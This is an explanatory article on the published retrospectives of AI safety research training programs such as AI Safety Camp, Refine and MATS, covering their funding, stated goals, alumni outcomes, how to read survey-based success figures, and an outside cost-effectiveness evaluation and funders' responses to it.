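# Published retrospectives of AI safety research training programs: AI Safety Camp, Refine and MATS

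## What do AI safety training programs publish about themselves, and for whom?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Many people who want to work in it come from other fields, such as mathematics or law, and training programs give them a project, colleagues and sometimes an income for a few months. When a program ends, its organizers often publish a retrospective, which describes what participants produced, where they went afterwards and what the organizers would do differently. Some organizers call it a postmortem, whether or not the program failed. Many retrospectives appear on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two discussion sites with many readers in the field.

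AI Safety Camp, Refine and MATS have all published retrospectives. The programs differ so much in length, funding and purpose that the same number can mean quite different things in different retrospectives.

### The three programs

AI Safety Camp started because Linda Linsefors wanted other researchers to work alongside. According to AI Safety Camp's 2018 account, she raised this at a conference in London in November 2017 and left with a vague plan for a research retreat. A team of volunteers soon formed, including Remmelt Ellen, who still helps run the program. The first camp lasted ten days on Gran Canaria, but the program now runs online and part-time for three months. Participants work in teams, each under a research lead who proposes the project and is often not an established researcher. The 2024 camp had 159 participants and a staff of two, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has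 ended and there will be an AISC10*. AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, from January to April 2026, had 27 public projects and required ten hours a week.

AI Safety Camp pays participants a stipend only when it has the money. In 2025 the rate was $1,000 for a team member and $1,500 for a research lead, but the camp had no stipend money when it recruited leads for 2026. According to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp* page, three grantmakers had given the camp $600,000 by July 2022. The Future Fund gave the most ($290,000), followed by Effective Altruism Funds ($180,000) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($130,000). The camp has since relied on private donors. Linsefors has gone back to research, and the camp is still recruiting. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, gives November 13 to 29, 2026 as the latest window for joining a team.

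Refine ran once, in 2022. Adam Shimi set it up for conceptual alignment research, which means defining the problem of aligning AI with human intentions and looking for solutions, mainly through argument and theory rather than experiments on models. Shimi thought AI Safety Camp and MATS trained people to work on existing research directions, and wanted a program that produced independent researchers with their own ideas. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, hosted the three-month program, and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a grantmaker that has also supported AI Safety Camp, paid for it. The plan was for four or five fellows, each receiving about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing. Shimi expected more cohorts, but none followed.

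MATS, short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, first ran in the winter of 2021-22 as a joint effort of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative and the researcher Evan Hubinger. It is now an independent nonprofit led by co-executive directors Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith, and it counts 631 alumni. Fellows work 40 hours a week for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley or London, and meet for at least an hour a week with an established researcher who mentors them. Fellows pay nothing. MATS says those who start in January 2027 will get $6,400 a month, a computing budget, and housing, meals and travel. For summer 2026 MATS planned its largest cohort yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. During 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year, and in August it opened applications for a separate residency of 6 to 24 months. MATS (2026) describes the program as philanthropically funded, and the grantmaker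 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a large funder.

MATS has much more money than AI Safety Camp. It offered each summer 2026 fellow a $15,000 stipend, the same amount AI Safety Camp asked donors for in 2025 as the minimum needed to keep ten projects going without a full program.

### What organizers publish

Organizers admit mistakes in their accounts of lessons learned. AI Safety Camp published one after its first camp in 2018, and Refine published a postmortem in 2022. Such accounts are the best place to find out how a program's format failed in practice, but the organizers choose which failures to include. AI Safety Camp, for example, had a 14-page internal document with many more lessons, which it did not share with readers of its 2018 post.

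A cohort review covers one run of a program from selection to final presentations, usually with participants' ratings. MATS's 2024 retrospective on its winter 2023-24 cohort is an example. Organizers write these reviews within months of the program's end, so readers learn a good deal about whether participants valued the program but very little about what they did afterward. Readers can learn about that from an alumni survey, such as the one MATS also published in 2024, in which former participants describe their work months or years later. Because of the delay, some alumni don't answer.

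A list of outputs lets readers see the work for themselves. AI Safety Camp published one for its tenth edition, which ran from January to April 2025. The post is dated September 5, 2025, according to LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* page. Its entries summarize a wide range of projects, and most name the team. One team found that GPT-2, an early language model, relies heavily on punctuation marks in several of its layers while the newer model Gemma does not, and submitted a paper to the AAAI conference. Members of another project handed out flyers in San Francisco several days a week for three months and talked to thousands of people. The researcher Abram Demski lectured weekly on his own research agenda, and two of his four students became coauthors of his paper.

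Several teams openly acknowledged that their results were limited. A group of 23 people who studied how AI models handle numerical series called their findings preliminary and planned to continue the work. A team that compared brain recordings with GPT-2's internal activity found small correlations and wanted more experiments before trusting them.

Readers with the background can open and judge the papers on such a list, which a count of jobs doesn't allow. But the list doesn't show how many people dropped out or how much of the work would have happened without the program. Demski, for example, had a research agenda to lecture on before the students arrived. Any papers listed as submitted had also not yet been accepted.

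AI Safety Camp has also paid for an outside evaluation. It hired the consultancy Arb Research to survey and interview alumni, and was already quoting a preliminary result in a January 2024 appeal. Alumni may speak more freely to an outside evaluator than to the people who ran their program, but the program still pays the evaluator. Arb also had closer ties to the program than outside evaluators usually do, since AI Safety Camp itself lists Arb among the organizations that grew out of conversations at the camp.

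Funding appeals are openly one-sided, but they are often the best source on money. In its 2025 appeal for the eleventh edition, AI Safety Camp told donors that $40,000 would fund 25 projects, $70,000 would fund 35 projects and a third organizer, and $300,000 would fund stipends for 40 projects. The organizers credited the camp with 43 jobs for alumni in AI safety, 10 new organizations and $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began there. They itemized the grants, so readers can check the total. The grants add up to about $1.38 million, of which $594,000 went to a single project from the eighth edition, on policy proposals for high-risk AI. The total is therefore a poor guide to the typical project, though this is no criticism of the camp, since a program that backs many unusual ideas may well depend on a few successes.

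The job count is harder to interpret. The organizers listed only the positions they knew about, so the true number may be higher, and they did not compare it with the total number of past participants. They also said they considered positions at OpenAI "net negative", although their list includes one. MATS, by contrast, advertises mentors from OpenAI. One program may therefore consider a job harmful that the other counts as a success, which matters when comparing their totals.

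### Who reads them

Funders want to know what an additional donation would achieve. For its twelfth edition, in early 2026, AI Safety Camp referred prospective donors to its lists of outputs and told them that the Survival and Flourishing Fund would match their gifts. It is unclear how closely donors study such material. In the comments under the appeal for the eleventh edition, Jay Bailey called the camp the most cost-effective way he knew of to turn money into AI safety talent, but added that this was "largely based on vibes and not explicit calculation". Austin Chen, who had no first-hand view of the camp's quality and could not work out why other donors were not keener, gave a small sum but hesitated to give more.

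Applicants want to know about pay, mentors and the jobs a program might lead to. In its call for summer 2026, MATS said that participants had rated the previous program 9.4 out of 10 and that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. In its latest call, for January 2027, MATS gave the share as 75% of alumni who graduated before 2026. Neither percentage comes with the number of alumni who were asked or the number who answered.

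Organizers of other programs read retrospectives to learn what to copy and what to avoid. AI Safety Camp wrote its 2018 post partly for them, advising a limit of four people per team and inviting experienced organizers to run their own edition. Mentors and research leads need to know how many hours the work will take and what they will get back. Chris Leong, who led a project at the tenth camp, described the benefits in a comment for AI Safety Camp's donors, saying that weekly meetings had kept the work moving and that participants had come up with ideas Leong would never have considered. Leong also wanted the camp to filter its projects more strictly. Linsefors replied that every project already needed a plausible account of how it would help.

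### Custom or condition?

Organizers have their own reasons to publish, because the same post can attract applicants and reassure donors. The practice seems customary, since other programs publish such posts too. For instance, *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes what one summer's fellows worked on.

It is less clear whether any funder also requires a public retrospective. Manifund, the website where AI Safety Camp raises money from private donors, lists three requirements on the page for Ellen, in *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*. These are a signed grant agreement, a minimum sum in pledges and Manifund's approval. The grant agreement could require reports, but those could stay private. It is also unclear whether the LTFF or Coefficient Giving has ever made publication a condition of a grant to these programs. If no funder has,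 a program can choose not to publish a retrospective after a bad year, and the published ones will give too favorable a picture of the programs as a whole.

### How to read "75% work in AI safety"

Take an invented program with 100 participants. A year after it ends, the organizers send all of them a survey. Forty reply, and 30 of those 40 work in AI safety. (That this gives the same percentage as MATS's latest call is a coincidence.)

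The response rate, the share of people sent the survey who answered it, is 40%. Among those who answered, 75% work in AI safety. For the whole cohort the share depends on the 60 who kept silent. If *q* is the share of them who work in the field, then

$$\text{share of the cohort} = 0.40 \times 0.75 + 0.60 \times q = 0.30 + 0.60q$$

The share of the whole cohort working in AI safety could be anywhere from 30% (if *q* is zero) to 90% (if *q* is one). It is 75% only if the 60 people who didn't reply work in AI safety at the same rate as those who did. They may not, since someone who has gone back to an old job has little reason to fill in a form about a career in AI safety. If only a quarter of them are in the field, the share for the cohort falls to 45%. The bias could also run the other way, if the busiest researchers are the ones who ignore surveys. The organizers can't tell from the 40 replies,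 but they could look up the other 60 on public profiles, or pick ten of them at random and keep contacting them until they answer.

Even if the true figure turned out to be 75 out of 100, it would not measure the program's counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program. Most people who apply to an AI safety program already want to work in AI safety. If 60 of the 100 would have done so anyway, the program added 15, and if all 75 would have, it added none, at least by this measure. Participants often can't tell. Tristan Williams, a former research lead who commented on AI Safety Camp's appeal, had "no idea" what the counterfactual impact was, but knew that two team members had moved into AI safety and that at least one gave the project much of the credit.

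The usual remedy is to compare participants with similar people who did not take part, such as applicants whom the program narrowly rejected. If 75 of 100 participants now work in AI safety and 60 of 100 narrowly rejected applicants do, a rough first estimate of the program's effect is 15 percentage points. Selectors presumably had some reason to prefer the people they took, so part of the gap may have existed before the program began. Rejected applicants can also join other funded programs, several of which appear on Larkin's map of the field. If many do, the comparison measures the program's advantage over those alternatives, which is smaller than its advantage over no training.

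It is also difficult to measure whether a program helped people enter the field sooner. Ariel Gil, whose AI Standards Lab began as an AI Safety Camp project, guessed in a testimonial for the camp that getting a full-time job in the field would have taken at least a year longer without it. If Gil is right, a survey that only records where people work three years later would not show this effect.

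## How did the first AI Safety Camp and Refine measure up to their own goals?

The organizers of the first AI Safety Camp and of Refine each published a goal before their program began and afterwards reported whether they had reached it. The camp's goal included numbers and deadlines, so it is easier to check.

### The first camp

*AI Safety Research Camp* (McGrath, Ellen, Linsefors and colleagues, 2018) set three targets in February, two months before the camp. By the last day, three of five teams should have initial results and a draft paper that their expert advisors found promising. Within six months, the research community should have found at least three drafts promising. Within a year, at least three participants should have funding or a research role in AI safety or strategy.

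The organizers set these targets for a July camp of about 20 people. They had planned the April camp in Gran Canaria as a small test of the format in a 12-person Airbnb. But 32 people applied, most with strong applications, so the organizers booked a whole hostel and ran the full camp three months early. They accepted 25 people, four of whom could not come. Participants formed five teams and prepared online for about six weeks before they met. The camp cost €11,572, or about €550 per attendee, excluding the organizers' unpaid labor and some items they paid for themselves.

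In June 2018 Ellen and Linsefors reported on two of the three targets. They said the camp had met the target for funding and jobs in less than a month. The only funding they mentioned was from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to the team working on bounded rationality, so they presumably counted each team member separately. Many participants had already been junior researchers or had decided to work in the field, and some might have found funding without the camp. At least two people changed their career plans toward AI safety, and eight more said they felt more motivated or more confident about doing research.

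Ellen and Linsefors said it was too soon to tell whether the camp had met its goal for draft papers. They did not return to its target for the last day, but the camp probably missed it, since they mentioned only one team that was writing a paper.

That paper is the only one among the three outputs the organizers have since listed from the first camp. The others are a piece of software and a blog post, about a quarter of which its author attributed to work at the camp. The paper is about reinforcement learning in situations where the outcome depends on a prediction of what the learner will do. It came out in December 2020 and received a spotlight presentation at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. The camp seems to have missed its goal of three promising drafts in six months, unless some drafts were left off the list, but one team produced something far better than a promising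 draft, though it took years. Linsefors was one of the paper's four authors, and Tom McGrath, another organizer, worked on the software, so these outputs are not purely the work of people the camp had recruited.

Later editions added more papers, including one from the fifth camp on AI agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. In their notes on these outputs, the organizers sometimes doubted that the camp had made much difference. They wrote that one post from the second camp probably owed little to the camp, because its author had been busy with other things during the retreat. They also recorded Ellen's opinion that Adam Shimi, who co-wrote a series of posts from the fourth camp, would probably have written about as much without the camp.

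The 2018 report was also meant to help whoever ran the next camp. Ellen and Linsefors had accepted people on condition that they find a team, which left those people unsure whether they had a place. They had also tried to choose people, topics and teams all at once, which worked, but they wanted a simpler process. They wanted smaller teams too, because one team of five had split when its topic proved too small. Finding advisors was awkward because senior researchers were slow to answer emails. If the organizers waited until teams had chosen topics, help might come too late, but writing earlier would mean asking many people with the wrong expertise. The sessions meant to help teams get unstuck also took up daylight hours that the teams wanted for research.

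Because of the early start, the organizers rushed out documents and did not compare enough venues, and by the end most were too exhausted to lead a second camp soon. Some participants took over and organized the next one in Prague with a Czech effective altruism group. The fuller account of what went wrong is in the 14-page internal review, so outsiders can't tell which mistakes did the most harm.

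### Refine's 0 out of 5

In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), Shimi attributed the lack of new research directions to newcomers absorbing their mentors' view of the problem before they have a chance to find another. At Refine, he was the only mentor and tried to give useful feedback on any approach without pushing one of his own. Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how one can know anything about alignment. For the next ten weeks they proposed ideas, discussed their weaknesses, and either developed them or wrote them up and moved on.

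The five participants were Linsefors, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake and Paul Bricman. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about alignment a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Shimi also arranged for five established outside researchers, including Evan Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy, to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them.

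Conjecture's postmortem, *What I Learned Running Refine*, came out on November 24, 2022, a few weeks after the program ended. In it, Shimi restated the goal of creating researchers with "radically different agendas" and scored the program 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were fairly close to established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. Shimi did not say which participant fit which description.

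The same post lists many things that went well. Participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and Shimi found some of them exciting. They also got to know many researchers and became more productive. In a survey at the end, all five said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Few programs ask participants to make that comparison, but the answers may have been favorable partly because they went to the person who had just mentored the participants for three months.

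Shimi also reported that several alignment researchers thought the participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem, and acknowledged in a footnote that others had been negative. The postmortem doesn't include the five judges' individual verdicts, so the 0 out of 5 is Shimi's own score.

Shimi blamed the result on three ways the program was poorly aimed at its goal, including its advertising and its selection of participants. He had advertised on effective altruism and rationalist websites and chat groups, so the applicants were too similar, with no hope of finding, say, a linguist or a sociologist. Participants needed several traits to start independent work right after the program: they had to want to work on conceptual alignment immediately, cope with the emotional and financial strain of working alone, come up with their own ideas, and learn from mistakes. Most did well on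 these traits, but each fell short on at least one.

The third failure was in the teaching. Participants had mostly discussed two of Shimi's own concepts and received feedback on their ideas. Shimi now thought they should have begun by doing explicit exercises, surveying existing research broadly, and finding as many holes as possible in current thinking about alignment. This partly reversed his view from July, when he had complained that people wrongly believed they needed to know all the earlier literature, and had put understanding of the alignment problem last among three selection criteria.

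All three explanations are plausible, but one cohort of five can't show which of them mattered, if any did. Shimi wanted people like Christiano and Kosoy, who are rare, so a program could do everything right and still not produce one from five participants in three months. When a commenter asked whether other programs had statistics on how many conceptual researchers they produced, Shimi knew of none, so there was nothing to compare the score with.

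Shimi had also come to doubt the goal itself. He thought that training people to find new directions left the hardest part, working out what would solve alignment, to the next generation. That could make sense if there were plenty of time, or if he had no plan of his own, but he was leading a team at Conjecture that worked on this question. He also thought he was worse at running training programs than almost anyone else he knew who ran them.

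This was one of Shimi's reasons for not running a second cohort. The others were that aiming at the goal properly would take more effort, and that MATS was already expanding conceptual research and seemed open to Refine's ideas. He might well have stopped even if the score had been better.

### What the five did next

Shimi scored people's plans a few weeks after the program, but research agendas usually take years to develop. Four years later, the participants' own pages and publications are better evidence than those scores.

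Leake is the strongest case against the count of zero. Leake is co-founder and head of research at Orthogonal, a European nonprofit that works on agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason and choose. When Orthogonal's founders announced it, they named QACI as its main agenda. QACI is an attempt to define mathematically a goal that even a superintelligent AI could safely pursue, and Leake later worked out a formal version with Julia Persson. Orthogonal still seems to be active, since allai.events' *Research Talks* (2026) lists a July speaker who works with it. Whether this work counts as radically different is a matter of judgment, because QACI is a distinctive proposal but agent foundations was an established field long before Refine.

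Gietelink Oldenziel has mostly created places for other theorists to work and meet. In *Announcing ILIAD*, Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel (2024) introduced a conference on theoretical alignment, which has since had two successors. Gietelink Oldenziel's 2026 posts, many of them co-written, include announcements of a training course, several fellowships and a new alignment journal.

Chin has moved to AI governance. He is now a research affiliate at Oxford and a founding member of the AI Standards Lab. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Chin Ze Shen*, he used his time at Refine to explore what AI safety could learn from engineering safety, and he is still doing so. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses ideas from accident theory and hazard analysis to trace, step by step, how six kinds of AI risk could lead to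 disaster. Chin also co-wrote the report *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026).

A year after Refine, Bricman was working on how to test AI models for dangerous knowledge. Publishing the correct answers to a bioterrorism test would reveal dangerous information. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed putting each correct answer through a one-way scrambling function before publication. Testers can then scramble a model's answer the same way and check whether the two match, without being given the correct answer. It is unclear what Bricman is doing now.

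Linsefors returned to AI Safety Camp and, in 2024, posted a call for people to lead projects at its tenth edition. Linsefors's more recent research, supported by Coefficient Giving and the company Goodfire, tests a theory of how a neural network can fit many separate computations into the same neurons.

By Shimi's own standard, the score might now be 1 out of 5 if one is generous to QACI, so his verdict has more or less held. His more hopeful prediction in the same post, that most or all of the participants would make relevant contributions to the field, has also more or less held, since all five went on to do some work on AI safety. It is less clear how much of this work is due to Refine. Linsefors had started AI Safety Camp almost five years earlier and would very likely have stayed in the field anyway. Chin's later work has the clearest link to Refine, because it continues a topic he explored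 there.

### How others used the postmortem

Some of Refine's ideas may have reached MATS. In the comments on Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi said he had given the MATS organizers some material, including a short reading list on the history of science, to show participants how messy most scientific progress had been and how useful a productive mistake could be. He believed MATS planned to include this in a future program, but did not say that it had done so. He did not expect MATS to replace Refine's effort to recruit people from very different backgrounds, though he thought another program, PIBBSS, might.

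In June 2023, anonymous critics published a long attack on Conjecture's research and leadership. They gave Refine only two sentences, in an introductory description of the company, and concluded from Shimi's retrospective that the project had apparently not achieved its goals. They did not mention the posts, the survey or anything the participants had done since. Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" but did not mention Refine in their reply.

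### AFFINE, a later attempt

From April 28 to May 28, 2026, AFFINE's organizers tried something similar in Hostačov, near Prague, with a seminar on aligning superintelligent AI. Like Shimi, they thought the field lacked good ways of stating its central problem and that newcomers settled too quickly for existing ones. They also thought there were too few good mentors. They invited some, including Linsefors, but participants mostly taught each other, using an app to show which topics they could explain.

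AFFINE had 30 participants, but the organizers did not say how many answered the survey. On average, respondents gave 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment, and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. The retrospective came out about a month after the seminar ended, so respondents had little time to judge the long-term effect.

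The seminar organizers' goal is harder to pin down than Shimi's, which was also vague but clear enough for him to conclude that he had failed. Before the seminar, in Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, they told donors that participants would develop a deep understanding of many technical topics. Afterwards, they wrote that the best measure of success would be how freely participants had learned to think, without worrying about output. They admitted that they could not measure this, but believed they had succeeded.

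Participants didn't believe at first that nobody would judge them on results, and kept trying to guess what the organizers secretly wanted. It helped to tell them plainly that they were there for ambitious theory and that nobody expected much progress in a month. The organizers acknowledged that they had scheduled too much. They had also thought at first that including participants from governance and communications was a bit of a mistake, but later decided they wanted more of them. They hope to hold another seminar as early as the end of 2026, with more free time and a curriculum that starts with the hard problems and the obvious flaws in current thinking. Shimi recommended a similar starting point in 2022.

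## Did an outside evaluation of AI Safety Camp persuade funders?

AI Safety Camp's organizers evaluated the first camp themselves in 2018. In 2023, while the camp was running out of money, they hired outsiders to evaluate it.

In its funding case from late that year, AI Safety Camp attributed the shortage to the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose money had funded some of the camp's grants. The organizers froze $255,000 in case they had to return it. In June they also froze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator left, and Linsefors and Ellen ran the ninth camp as volunteers. They still had $99,000, but they could spend it only on stipends.

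According to Linsefors, the organizers commissioned Arb Research largely to test their own belief that the camp worked, because they had never had enough staff for a proper follow-up study. They also hoped to learn whether the in-person camps had done more good than the online ones, since they were thinking of bringing them back. A good result would help with fundraising too.

Arb's two directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both alumni of the camp and have friends in its community. Arb disclosed this in a note added to the evaluation, and also disclosed that both directors and both organizers could comment before publication. Leech stepped back and put Sam Holton, who had no connection to the camp, in charge, with Yagudin as co-author. In the results, Arb named Leech as a typical example of the survey respondents who said the camp had been pivotal for them. The survey had only 24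 respondents, so one person's answers could affect the findings.

### How Arb counted new researchers

Holton and Yagudin thought the camp was too short to make people permanently more productive. They expected it to mainly affect the number of researchers, so they tried to estimate how many participants had become AI safety researchers only because of the camp. They assumed that more AI safety research is good and that the camp harms neither its participants nor the field.

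They sent a survey to participants from all the camps, and 24 of 249 replied. Four respondents (16.7%) said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, though elsewhere the evaluation gives the number as five. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. People with strong feelings about a program are more likely to answer a survey about it, so Holton thought 16.7% was probably too high. If the camp had been pivotal for none of the 225 people who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%.

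Arb looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had answered the survey. All three camps took place online, and enough time had passed for participants to publish something. Twenty-one of them had published on AI or AI safety after the camp but not before it, not counting their camp project and anything that grew out of it. Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

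Holton trusted this figure most and estimated, with 70% confidence, that the rate for future camps would be 5 to 10%. He had expected almost everyone to be heading into AI safety anyway, and was surprised by how many people seemed to owe their position to the camp.

Arb had no comparison group and identified the eight by judging individual histories, so they may include people who would have entered the field anyway. The count could also be too low, because it leaves out people who went into work that produces no publications. The second step would also have excluded an experienced machine learning researcher whom the camp had drawn into safety.

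Holton's 70% confidence also looks a little high. If the true rate were about 8%, the result for a group of 101 people would fall outside 5 to 10% almost a third of the time by chance alone. The 70% therefore hardly allows for mistakes about the eight people, or for later camps being different. The 1.6% is too low if Arb was right about the eight, because eight out of all 249 people would already be 3.2%.

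### What a new researcher costs

Arb divided the camp's yearly budget by the number of researchers it expected the camp to produce:

$$\text{cost per new researcher} = \frac{\text{yearly budget}}{\text{participants} \times \text{conversion rate}}$$

The organizers had proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and Arb assumed 100 participants. The table applies the formula to each budget. Arb calculated the rows for 5% and 10%, and the other two rows use the rates from its survey and its career tracking.

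| Conversion rate | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (survey, no silent participant converted) | $37,500 | $187,500 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 7.9% (career tracking) | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |

Arb's own four results range from $6,000 to $60,000. The headline range, which the organizers quoted in their January 2024 appeal, was $12,000 to $30,000. It excludes the lowest and highest results by pairing the small budget only with the low conversion rate and the large budget only with the high rate. This would make sense if more money raised the conversion rate, for instance by paying for stipends, but Arb had no evidence that it did. Even Arb's preferred rate of 7.9% gives $38,000 with the larger budget, which is outside the headline range. To Holton's credit, the evaluation includes all four results, so readers can see what the headline range leaves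 out.

A bigger weakness is that the budgets were for proposed future camps, while the conversion rate came from three past camps with about 34 tracked participants each. Arb assumed that a camp three times that size, with a new format, would convert people at the same rate. The smaller budget was also very tight, covering software and four months' pay for two organizers, who would get the program started but give teams no continuous support.

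Arb compared the result with grants from the LTFF, which had paid about $53,000 a year for people to build up their skills in AI safety and about $80,000 a year for a working researcher. The comparison favored the training grants by assuming that each one produced a researcher who would otherwise have been lost to the field. The camp looks like better value than those grants at $12,000 or $30,000, slightly worse at $60,000, and much worse at $187,500. Arb tentatively concluded that paying for new researchers through the camp was slightly better than funding a typical AI safety project, but said this depended on the quality of the researchers and on whether the field was short of people or of money to pay them.

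Arb had no comparable figure for MATS. Marius Hobbhahn, who had attended both programs, wrote under the January 2024 appeal that the camp was less valuable but probably about 50 times cheaper. Another reader multiplied Arb's estimate of the camp's cost per new researcher by 50 and got $600,000 to $1.5 million for MATS, which seemed far too high. But Hobbhahn apparently meant the cost per participant. AI Safety Camp put its own cost per participant at $600 to $3,000 and guessed that MATS's was around $50,000. Nobody could calculate MATS's cost per new researcher from that guess without knowing what share of its participants it turned into researchers.

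### Quality, papers and pay

Arb counted researchers without judging the quality of their work, which it thought too hard to assess. A commenter on the appeal objected that a few people produce most of the value in research, so the total value of alumni's work would be a better measure than the number who do research. Linsefors agreed that this mattered. She said the camp had some very successful alumni, but she was less sure how far they would have got without it.

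Of the eight career changers, Arb named Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, as typical and Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, as the most impressive. Among the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, it singled out Lucius Bushnaq of Apollo Research. These names help readers who know the field, but where researchers work doesn't show how valuable they are.

The answer depends heavily on such assumptions, as an exchange in the comments on the evaluation shows. Arb first estimated that the camp produced about 333 years of research per $1 million, assuming that each new researcher cost $30,000 and would work for ten years. When a commenter objected, Arb discounted later work by 20% a year and left out the half of recruits it assumed would become engineers, which lowered the estimate to about 75 years. A three-year delay before people entered the field would halve that figure. Arb had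 still not compared one researcher's work with another's.

The same critic thought the camp's recent output was poor. Of the papers on its list, only two dated from 2022 or later, one in a second-tier journal and one in a conference workshop, although the latest camp had 52 participants. Bushnaq replied that the whole list contained only eight papers. There were six in the first four years and two in the next two, a small drop that could easily be chance with numbers this low. Linsefors pointed out that the list covered only work done directly on camp projects, while most of the benefit came from what people learned and did later. Ellen said the camp did not aim for selective conferences, and he linked to about 50 outputs, including blog posts. He accepted that a fall in papers, grants and jobs relative to the camp's size would have been a bad sign.

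Several people were bothered that the camp had paid for its own evaluation. Linsefors said she and Ellen had asked for an honest assessment and were unlikely to hire Arb again whatever it found. One commenter thought this helped only a little, because people feel indebted to anyone who has paid them, and because Arb would want other clients. Ellen had also worried about the conflict of interest and advised readers to treat the evaluation with some skepticism. Bushnaq agreed that an independently commissioned study would be better evidence, but wondered who would have commissioned it.

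The suspicion of bias is fair, but Arb doesn't appear to have hidden unfavorable findings. It published the 1.6% and $60,000 figures and warned that participants might have entered the field anyway. The payment and the friendships are more likely to have influenced the many small choices, such as whom to count among the eight and which two of the four costs to include in the summary.

### Why the LTFF declined

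Oliver Habryka, who had assessed the camp for the LTFF, gave his reasons in a comment that AI Safety Camp reposted under its appeal. He had looked at the research leads and teams for an upcoming online camp, which he thought was the 2023 one, and "felt unexcited about almost all the research directions and research leads". He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few, so he recommended against a grant. He was too busy to fully evaluate the ninth camp, but guessed that most of its projects would not interest him much.

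Habryka still thought well of the LTFF's grants to earlier camps. He did not want to rely on those camps' results, as Arb seemed to, because the new research leads looked markedly worse to him and the camp now depended more on them. Bushnaq, who had attended the sixth camp, confirmed part of this, saying that established mentors had proposed the projects in his year but not in the ninth camp. But he thought the new projects looked no worse on average, although he had only glanced at them.

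Arb's evidence couldn't settle this disagreement, because Arb had tracked participants from the fourth to the sixth camps, the last of which took place in 2022, and Habryka's doubts were mainly about the camps that followed. The sixth camp could have been good value for money even if the eighth wasn't. Holton thought it would be interesting to repeat the analysis for the much larger eighth camp, but nobody seems to have done so, although its participants have now had more than three years to publish.

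Linsefors's main reply was that the camp serves a wider range of people than MATS. MATS looks for the best people and gives them the best mentors, which she thought was great but impossible to do for everyone. The camp deliberately has a lower bar, takes part-time participants, and draws its leads from a much larger pool. She argued that anyone who thinks only programs like MATS are worth running must believe both that only top talent matters and that selection never misses any of it. She doubted the first belief and found the second "kind of insane". As evidence, she pointed to camp participants who later got into MATS.

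She is surely right that selective programs miss good people, but a funder also needs to know how many of them the camp finds and at what cost, which her argument doesn't address. In 2025, commenting on that year's AI Safety Camp appeal, she added that Habryka's view was one person's opinion. The camp accepts any project that meets a minimum standard, so she expected most readers to dislike many of the projects but disagree about which ones. She also noted that Habryka had turned against funding the camp at the same time as money became scarce throughout AI safety.

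Some potential donors also had doubts about Ellen. He had shared essays arguing that nobody can keep advanced AI under control. The critic in the comments considered these crankery and worried that Ellen could not tell good research from bad. Another commenter feared that careless advocacy from Ellen's projects would make people in AI safety look uninformed. Ellen admitted that he had posted some of the material before it was ready, said he had become more selective, and asked critics to examine the argument itself. He described his four projects for the ninth camp as carefully scoped, and Linsefors ran the rest, which were the large majority.

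In the discussion of the camp's funding case, Ellen explained that the organizers had not applied to Coefficient Giving's regular grant programs because they thought the camp didn't fit them. Their one short application to the grantmaker, sent in early 2023 to replace the FTX money, was unsuccessful. He also suspected that his public criticism of the grantmaker's support for AI companies had not helped.

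### Where the money came from

When the organizers warned in January 2024 that the ninth camp might be the last, donors had pledged $7,000 on Manifund. The pledges would lapse unless they reached $28,000. Manifund extended the deadline by two weeks, and the camp eventually raised $65,500 there. Other private donors gave $7,500, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $30,000 through its faster "speculation" grants but did not award a main grant. The total of $103,000 was enough for the tenth camp to go ahead in 2025. That camp received 405 applications, 65% more than the year before.

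The organizers appealed for money again on January 21, 2025, in *We don't want to post again* (Remmelt, 2025). In the comments, John Salter asked what participants would otherwise have been doing, much the same question Arb had tried to answer a year earlier. He also asked whether stipends were worth their cost, which Linsefors calculated at 76% of the full budget. The $40,000 option, together with $21,000 left over from earlier camps, would pay Ellen and his fellow organizer Robert Kralisch $30,500 each. It is unclear how much the appeal raised in total, but the eleventh camp went ahead.

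Before it began, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations up to $110,000. AI Safety Camp presented the offer on its donation page as a sign of the fund's confidence in the camp's approach and record. The first $20,000 came from three gifts. Two of them, totaling $15,000, were for projects to stop or pause AI development. The organizers wanted $126,000 to cover the twelfth camp's basic costs, and up to $180,000 so that they could plan further ahead and look for another organizer.

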